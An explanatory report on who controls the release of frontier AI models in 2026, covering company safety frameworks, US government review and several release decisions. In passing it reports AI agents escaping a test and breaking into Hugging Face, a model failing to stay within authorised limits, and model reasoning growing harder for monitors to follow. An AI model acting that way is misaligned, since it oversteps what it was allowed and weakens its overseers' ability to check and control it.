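# Who Decides Whether Frontier AI Is Released: Companies, Governments and the Power to Permit

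## What it means to decide a release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small number of companies build such models, and each must decide whether anyone outside the company may use them. To release a model is to make it available outside its developer, whether to chosen partners, to paying customers or as files that anyone can download. Solaiman (2023) surveyed five years of releases in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* and found that the organisations developing the systems largely determined how they were released, with no standards body to define a responsible release. In 2026 governments, above all the American government, began to intervene in these decisions. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that June that the US government was able and willing to stop a model from spreading,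 but that it was unclear who should make that decision or on what evidence.

People on all sides of this dispute talk about "permission" to release a model, but the term is too broad. A model reaches outsiders in stages, and the people who can stop it differ from stage to stage. Some have the legal authority to do so, while others can only because the developer would rather not defy them.

### From training to open weights

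A model begins as a training run, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. At this stage the developer can halt the run or delete the result without anyone outside the company ever learning of it. Solaiman puts such systems at the "fully closed" end of her scale, where even a model's existence may be known only to part of the company.

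Internal use comes next, often well before any outsider has access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Unlike in development, the system is already doing real work, often with fewer safeguards than the version customers will later use. Companies run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model write experimental code or launch training runs. The developer can shut all of this down immediately, although the code the model has written will remain. Only the developer can do so, because outsiders mostly do not know what is running.

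A model used only internally has not been released in the ordinary sense, but its status under European law is less clear. The EU's AI Act attaches many duties to "placing on the market", which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur defines as first making a system or general-purpose model available on the Union market. This is close to the ordinary sense of release. But the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper read this as a sign that internal use can count. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a book chapter on this point, treats the question as open.

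The first outsiders to get a model are usually trusted partners, organisations that receive it before the general public. This begins a staged release, in which a small group gets access first and wider groups follow. In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2 by size instead, releasing four versions over nine months, smallest first. Widening the audience for a single model is now more common. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures, recommends starting with selected users of a hosted model, one that runs on machines the developer controls, because the developer can then update or shut down every instance with little disruption.

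General access opens the same arrangement to everybody, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Users see answers but never hold the weights, so the developer can still close an account, limit the number of requests, add a filter or turn the model off. Withdrawing access now causes more disruption than it did at the partner stage, because businesses have built products on the model. Withdrawal also cannot recover what users have already obtained, such as a partner's list of a hundred flaws that the model helped it find in banking software.

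A developer cannot take back an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and the developer can remove only its own copy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes open weights from full openness, where the developer also publishes the training data and source code, but the difference hardly affects whether a model can be taken back. Restricting downloads to approved people does not help much. Solaiman judges it an unreliable technical barrier because recipients can pass the files on. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer a hosted version first and the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

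A government can't reverse the release of an open-weight model, but it may still be able to limit the model's use. The largest models are too big for ordinary computers, so most people who want to use an open-weight one need a company to run it for them. *Beyond Release* (2025) draws a general distinction between whether a component is available and whether a given person has the resources and skill to use it. A government that pressured the big hosting companies could make an open-weight model much harder to use. This would not stop a well-equipped group with its own machines, which may be the group the government was worried about.

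### Six powers in one word

In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the request of the White House. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Compliance Week quoted a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted". They could both have been right, the official about the law and Altman about what OpenAI was going to do.

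Legal authority is a right, under a statute, a contract or a court order, to make a decision that binds someone else. Practical ability is the capacity to bring about the result. Either can exist without the other, in ways that depend on the power in question. There are at least six such powers, and the examples use an invented developer, Larkfield.

The plainest is the power to approve. Where it exists in law, release is forbidden until an authority says yes, and the usual name for that is licensing. De facto licensing is the situation in which no law requires approval but developers do not release without it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from a think tank hostile to the administration, argues that the United States reached that situation in the summer of 2026. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is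 opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* likewise counted permission to release a model among the things in American life that are voluntary in name only. *Larkfield's lawyers say that it may ship on Monday, and its board waits until Thursday, when a minister's aide rings to say that nobody minds.*

A power to delay is weaker on paper, since the clock eventually runs out. In a market where a lead may last a few months it can hurt almost as much as a refusal. It is also easy to acquire without any legal right, because anybody who controls something that the developer wants before launch, such as a test result or a government contract, can make the developer wait. *The law gives a ministry 30 days to examine Larkfield's model, the ministry's laboratory takes 70, and Larkfield waits for all 70.*

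Developers choose recipients every day by deciding whom to accept as a customer. A government may do it too, by forbidding supply to certain countries or nationalities, or by asking to see the list of partners. Here the right is often stronger than the ability. Solaiman notes that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their screens or their credentials. *Larkfield admits forty hospitals and no banks, and a hospital contractor lends his password to a cousin who works at a bank.*

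To attach conditions is to say yes, provided that something holds: that the model refuses certain requests, say, or that the developer keeps records of who asked what. On a hosted model the developer can enforce such terms by machine. Once people have the weights, the terms remain binding in law and users can disable the controls that were meant to secure them. *Larkfield's licence forbids anyone to strip out the weapons filter, and a student strips it out in an afternoon.*

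The AI Act divides the power to withdraw in two. In the wording of the European Commission's *Article 3*, withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, while recall aims to get back, take out of service or disable a system that users already have. Both definitions are of AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 93* carries the same vocabulary over to general-purpose models, and lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. For a hosted model the two come to much the same act. For open weights a withdrawal would stop new official downloads, and a complete recall would mean finding every copy. Borders matter as well. *A court in one small country orders Larkfield to withdraw its model worldwide, and Larkfield blocks users in that country and goes on selling everywhere else.*

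Last is the power to demand information, on which the other five depend, because nobody can sensibly delay or withdraw a model without knowing what it does. Kwon and Casper examine a US Senate proposal of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which officials could ask for a model's code, data and weights. They point out that the officials would first have to know which company to ask, and that a purely internal system gives off no signal. It can also go the other way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, has no general right to see unreleased models. It sees them anyway, under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes. *A regulator may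 demand any document that Larkfield holds, and has never heard of the model it ought to be asking about.*

With a hosted model, all six powers ultimately depend on control of the same machines. A public authority that wants the model shut off must get either the developer or the cloud company that rents it the computers to do so. None of the six powers lets anyone force a developer to release a model, so a company can keep its best model to itself without anyone else's permission.

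### The American default

No general federal statute in the United States requires a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in June 2025 that no federal legislation had established broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. A year later, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary government review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order states that its review section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that July, still listed compulsory testing before release as something Congress might consider.

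Congress has considered several proposals since then but enacted none. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Anthropic circulated its own bill, which would let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal went furthest, proposing to require federal approval before high-risk systems are released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her plan as a framework that has not yet been introduced as a bill.

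On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that a leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still being revised. Three days later, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law. It also described the accord that the heads of the main AI companies signed with President Trump in September as voluntary. The default therefore still holds in December 2026. Democrats take over both houses in January with a Republican in the White House, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

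The word "general" matters in that statement because narrower laws written for other purposes can still apply to a model. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order under export-control law led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. The executive order's disclaimer does not prevent this, since it limits only what officials may create under one section of that order.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, also created a federal duty to report. It had the Commerce Department require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. A second set of rules covered cloud companies. Of the six powers, the reporting duty used only the power to demand information, so a developer that had filed its report could release the model without waiting for an answer. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Several of the state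 bills that CSIS compared still use its method of identifying the largest models by the amount of computation used in training.

### Who claims which power

| Actor | Powers it claims | Footing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Approve, delay, choose recipients, attach conditions and withdraw, for their own models | Possession of the weights; contracts with users |
| White House | Delay; a say over recipients | Requests, which it calls voluntary |
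| US Commerce Department | Choose recipients by country or nationality; obtain information through CAISI | Export-control law; agreements with developers |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decide which models count as "covered" for government review | Executive Order 14409; developers take part by choice |
| European Commission | Demand information; attach conditions; seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | AI Act |
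| Chinese regulators | Approve public services at entry to the market | Published rules on generative AI |
| US states | Demand information; attach conditions, such as a published safety framework | State statutes |
| Courts | Uphold, block or order the use of the powers above | Constitutions, statutes and contracts |
| Outside testers | Obtain information and report on it | Mostly the developer's consent |

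Some of the powers in these rows have a firmer legal basis than others. The states' powers are set out in statutes, but they are modest. A typical state law requires a developer to write and publish a safety framework, which states the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards that must be in place if it finds them. Illinois also requires an outside evaluation. CSIS found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left out the requirement that had made an earlier Californian bill so contentious, that developers be able to shut a model down.

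American courts could play a larger part. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment's protection of speech may cover some model algorithms or outputs without ruling out regulation, and that a licensing scheme would also have to satisfy administrative law, which governs what agencies may do and how. Outside testers have the least authority. That could change a little under the September accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), its signatories agreed to hire, by 31 December 2026, an external auditor to check the developer's safety claims. An auditor can tell a board that a model is unsafe, but the companies have yet to set out the terms that determine whether the board must act on that warning.

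Three of the nine rows belong to one government, and companies have not always known which part of it to deal with. Gold found that companies were confused in June about who was directing AI policy, after the White House made the request to OpenAI and the Commerce Department issued the order against Anthropic.

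## How companies decide

The company that develops a model decides first whether to release it, and its decision is final unless a government intervenes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that describes how they make this decision, and the three processes are similar. Testers measure the model against a threshold, staff judge how much danger remains with safeguards in place, and someone senior approves the release or holds it back. The companies differ more in who makes that final decision and how much of the reasoning outsiders can read.

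### From test to decision

All three companies test whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and whether it could speed up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for hacking. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds one for manipulating people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and a lower warning level for models that might evade oversight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no hacking threshold, but it has one for misaligned systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) with enough access to commit serious sabotage.

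These thresholds are described in words, so someone has to interpret the test scores to decide whether a model has crossed one. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Google DeepMind concedes its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

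To leave a margin for error, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold that a model should reach before it reaches the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

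OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model at the High level before deploying it. For a model at the Critical level, the company must also do this during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

Anthropic's policy is less mechanical. For each threshold, it lists the protections the company plans to have. The protections against weapons misuse include automatic filters on requests, checks on trusted users and rewards for people who find ways round the filters. Anthropic makes its main judgement in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. It must produce a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

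Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the "ultimate determination" on deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up alongside the board. The board and the Trust must both approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

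At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's tests and safeguards. It advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, and the leadership decides. OpenAI said in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

Google DeepMind is less clear about who decides. Its framework leaves the matter to "the appropriate governance function", and its one-paragraph section on governance names nobody. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls that section thin and the accountability to outsiders limited. A separate corporate document, Google (2026), does identify a body that approves model releases, the Launch Review forum.

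| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned systems; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; automated research; evading oversight |
| What a threshold triggers | Planned protections; an argument about risk in a Risk Report | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk; a safety case at the critical level |
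| Who recommends | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | Launch Review forum |
| Who can overrule | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk is a major part of the case | Board committee can delay a release | Framework names no one |
| What the public sees | Risk Reports with some redactions; system cards | Findings with each frontier release | Model cards; framework reports on some models |
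| Who changes the rule | Board, in consultation with the Trust, on a proposal from the two deciders | OpenAI | Unnamed corporate bodies review changes |

The public mostly learns the result from a system card or model card, in which the developer describes a model and its test results. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant that this was the first model in its quicker "Instant" line that it was treating as High in both cybersecurity and biology. Google sometimes adds a fuller account, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Readers can learn from these documents what the company concluded, but to check the conclusion they would need access to the model, and often to the version without safeguards.

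Anthropic does the most to let others examine its reasoning. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and the company discloses every redaction in the public version. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the company has removed information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedure, but not whether it reached the right conclusion.

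### Four decisions in 2026

In April, Anthropic declined to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it gave selected organisations access under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could use the model's hacking capabilities for defence. Huang, who writes the newsletter *Agentic AI*, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic published a system card even though most people could not use the model. The partners could check whether it found real flaws in their own software, while everyone else had to rely on the card and whatever the partners chose to disclose.

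This decision is hard to trace to Anthropic's policy. The July 2026 version has no threshold for hacking, and the published list of amendments since February does not record the removal of one. The policy is also written for models that are either publicly deployed or used inside the company, and a model available only to partners does not clearly belong to either group. Anthropic's choice looks cautious, but the opposite choice would not obviously have broken its policy.

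OpenAI followed its framework more closely with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, after several days of internal tests, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and set up automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning during training and testing. The framework requires these measures at the Critical level, and OpenAI took them while the classification was still uncertain.

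On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, making it the company's first model to reach that level, and two days later it began a staged release. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access and relax some restrictions through Daybreak, its access scheme for cyber defence. It had already published a post about expanding Daybreak on 10 August, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages.

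OpenAI had promised in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra, so a few outsiders could challenge the company's findings, while the public had the system card. Forkast's *OpenAI’s Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* (2026) reported that the card also disclosed that the model's internal reasoning is much harder to read than its predecessor's. If that is right, it weakens one of the safeguards OpenAI announced in August, a monitor that has to follow the model's reasoning to work.

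On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is a fault in how the model behaves, and testing the three capabilities for which OpenAI has thresholds would not by itself reveal it. Outsiders could check very little, because customers cannot try an unreleased model and nobody demands proof that a company was right to be careful.

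Some outsiders might still want that proof, because a false alarm deprives customers of a useful product, and other developers' models may share the fault if it is real. OpenAI also still had the model after cancelling its release.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets the organisations, admits only approved teams and forbids them to resell or share their access. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Google said the model had found a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google planned to use the testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards and gave no date for a wider release. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary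 review.

In *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, Schenck (2026) expected AI Ultra subscribers to get access next, once Google was convinced that the model was robust enough. Thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google DeepMind updated Argon's model card the same day (*Model cards*).

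Thirteen days may have been enough, but Google had set no public test for Argon to pass before the second stage, so outsiders could not tell whether it had passed one. The framework is also looser at the partner stage, where it allows Google DeepMind to skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release to a small number of trusted testers if the unnamed governance function accepts the remaining risk.

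Glasswing, Daybreak and Fairwind all give defenders a head start on attackers, which is sensible for a model that finds flaws in software. They also let the developer decide who counts as a defender, although the White House has sometimes wanted a say in the list. None of the three frameworks has a published procedure for a hospital or small bank to appeal if it is not on the list.

### The author of the rule can change it

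A company that writes its own rules can change them when they become inconvenient. The best-documented example is the third version of Anthropic's policy, announced on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in a copy from May 2025, permitted deployment only if a model was far enough below the policy's thresholds or the company had put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it might have had to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

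Version 3.0 removed that unconditional pledge. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Some conditional promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic also promises to match those measures before going ahead.

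The company's reason is a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can produce the result that all of them want. The danger to society comes from all developers' models combined. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found that its old lists of required controls were too rigid for capabilities that nobody had seen yet.

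The argument has some force, since a pause by one company does not stop the others. But it relies on a prediction about what competitors would do, and Anthropic admits that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The old pledge was most valuable when keeping it would be expensive. Because several companies are close together in the race, a promise that holds only while the company is clearly ahead may never take effect.

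Anthropic does publish each new version with a list of changes, which the board must approve after consulting the Trust. There have been nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some later versions added checks. The April amendments stated that the company might pause even where no written commitment required it, and gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July the company narrowed the guaranteed readership of the full report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

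OpenAI has loosened its rule for similar reasons. It had said it would release nothing above medium risk, but in April 2025 it changed its framework so that it could consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026, the same month it was using the framework to assess Astra, OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

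Google DeepMind's framework has a similar clause, which lets its assessors take into account that another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release would add little risk. All three companies' frameworks therefore allow competitors' behaviour to affect whether a model is judged safe to release. Each such judgement can be correct, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful release becomes an argument for the next one. Only Anthropic requires its board and its Trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on this reasoning.

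New laws limit this freedom a little. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices meet California and EU requirements. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach, and the company can freely change the parts of it that go beyond what the law requires.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

When a company applies its own rule in private, its employees are often the only people who can tell whether it is doing so honestly. That is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, drew so much attention in October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into the software company Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees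 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October. Its spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026).

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and had investigated the Hugging Face incident from outside. He wrote that a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused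 him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI wrote in a letter to its board members and safety bodies that the way their dismissals were handled had discouraged former colleagues from speaking freely. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

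OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it was completing contracts with outside assessors, but declined to discuss the individual cases. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

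The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled information, and two of the researchers say managers objected to their contacts with outside testers. Whether those contacts broke a reasonable rule depends on what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share, and OpenAI has not published its evidence. Either way, an OpenAI employee considering telling an outside tester about a problem now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over such contacts, and does not know which contacts are allowed.

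On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' concerns about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule, as Lau and colleagues note. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes an essay by David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team. Robinson praised his colleagues' intentions but wrote that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of checking that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

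Under Anthropic's policy, employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. These reports all go to people inside the company, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be able to reach a member of the board.

### The case for leaving it to developers

One argument for letting developers decide is that they know their models best. A developer has the weights, the training records and the version without safeguards, and it employs the people who built the model. OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical by running its own tests on an unfinished model. Internal tests also revealed the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. An outside authority would need the same access, and staff able to use it, to judge either model as well as its developer can.

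Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August, and by the next day it had published the finding and was pausing internal work that did not meet its new controls. Before acting, an official would have needed to receive the evidence, understand it and find a legal power to use. Speed also helps after a release, when a hosted model turns out to need a new restriction.

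The third argument is liability. A developer whose model causes harm may face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has a reason to be careful. Leaving the decision with the developer also makes it clear who is to blame, because the developer can't point to an agency's approval. This reasoning works best for harms of ordinary scale. A company can't pay damages for a catastrophe that costs more than it is worth, and courts usually act after the harm is done.

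The threat of lawsuits does not always favour caution, because a developer can be taken to court for holding a model back as well as for building one. When AI companies pledged to slow down in September, four paying subscribers brought a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Florida, meanwhile, was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

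The four decisions of 2026 give the developers' side some support, because each company began by restricting or withholding its model although no general American law required it to. Since the developer knows the most about its model, it should do the testing and have the means to stop a release at once. That knowledge doesn't justify making the developer the sole judge of the results, because it also gains the most from selling the model. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

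## US government review before release

An executive order is an instruction from the American president to federal agencies. It can't impose a new duty on a private company unless a statute already allows it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government a powerful model before other outsiders used it. By the end of that month, before the process existed, OpenAI had withheld a model from the public because the White House asked it to.

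Earlier drafts of the order gave the government 90 days with a model, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, and people in the industry and among Trump's own advisers lobbied against those drafts. One of those advisers, the technology investor David Sacks, called the cut to "up to" 30 days a game changer because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

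### What the order asks for

The review starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, has officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. These officials also set a threshold, and a model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". The order does not otherwise define the term, and the Congressional Research Service suggested Congress might look into that gap.

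The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The wording leaves some doubt about whether its director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model crosses it. In practice, the choice of threshold largely determines which models cross it.

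The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding flaws in software.

Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot tell on its own whether its model is covered. The order therefore lets developers ask while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer may also work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The aim is to protect critical infrastructure. Another part of the order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate.

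Sacks expected the review to be narrower than the order's text suggests. He wrote that in the discussions he had joined, people agreed that the order would apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not to new version numbers of existing models. The order contains no such limit, so developers could rely only on his account of it.

Section 3 ends by disclaiming mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. But Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, and it prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, or never gave an answer, the developer could not sue under the order.

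Developers that decline to take part face no penalty under the order. The Congressional Research Service said this could leave gaps if major developers stayed away, as could criteria that were too narrow or a review too short to find the dangers. Agencies have to pay for the work from their existing budgets, and the Service found it unclear which of them would do technical jobs such as building the benchmark. Developers that take part may face probing questions about a model's design and training data. The government would then hold sensitive details about many models, which would make its systems attractive to hackers.

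### When the 30 days run

Under the order, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". This is earlier than public release, so the order does not create a 30-day wait before the public gets the model. The word "other" implies that the government is itself the first partner.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, plans to give a covered model to its partners on 31 March and to the public on 12 May, and the government uses the full 30 days.

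| Date | Under the order | If the 30 days ran before public release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Government gets access | No outsider has access |
| 31 March | Partners get access | Partners get access |
| 12 April | No change | Government gets access |
| 12 May | Public release | Public release |

Under the order, officials first see the model 30 days before any partner and 72 days before the public. On the mistaken reading, partners would get the model 12 days before officials did, so officials would see it too late to help choose the partners.

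In this example, Sacks was right that the review need not delay a release if Larkfield would have spent March finishing its own tests anyway, because the government can test at the same time. If the model was ready for partners on 1 March, the review delays it by up to 30 days, or less if officials finish early.

The order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with partners before public release. It also does not specify what should happen when a developer wants to skip the partners and release to everyone at once, as OpenAI was planning to do in June.

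### GPT-5.6

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, its next group of models, and Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview. It said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and that at the government's request it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman publicly called this bad news, writing that the preview had replaced an open launch and that the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. The Center for American Progress quotes both statements.

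On 8 July, the administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, according to an Axios report that the Center also quotes. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Accounts differ on how much say officials had over the partners. OpenAI's public statement implies only that it told the government who they were. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, says the government vetted them. The business news site PYMNTS says the administration approved them, which is closer to Altman's memo. OpenAI may have sent officials a list and dropped any name they disliked, in which case it could honestly say either that it had told the government who the partners were or that the government had approved them.

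Thirteen days is less than half the time the order allows for review, but those days fell outside the period the order covers, which is before partners get a model. The White House asked OpenAI to add a partner stage that it had not planned, and OpenAI ended that stage only after officials had cleared a wider launch. Officials also had another five weeks to finish the review process itself. Judging by its version number, GPT-5.6 was the kind of new version that Sacks had expected the order not to cover, although a version number is a poor guide to how well a model can hack.

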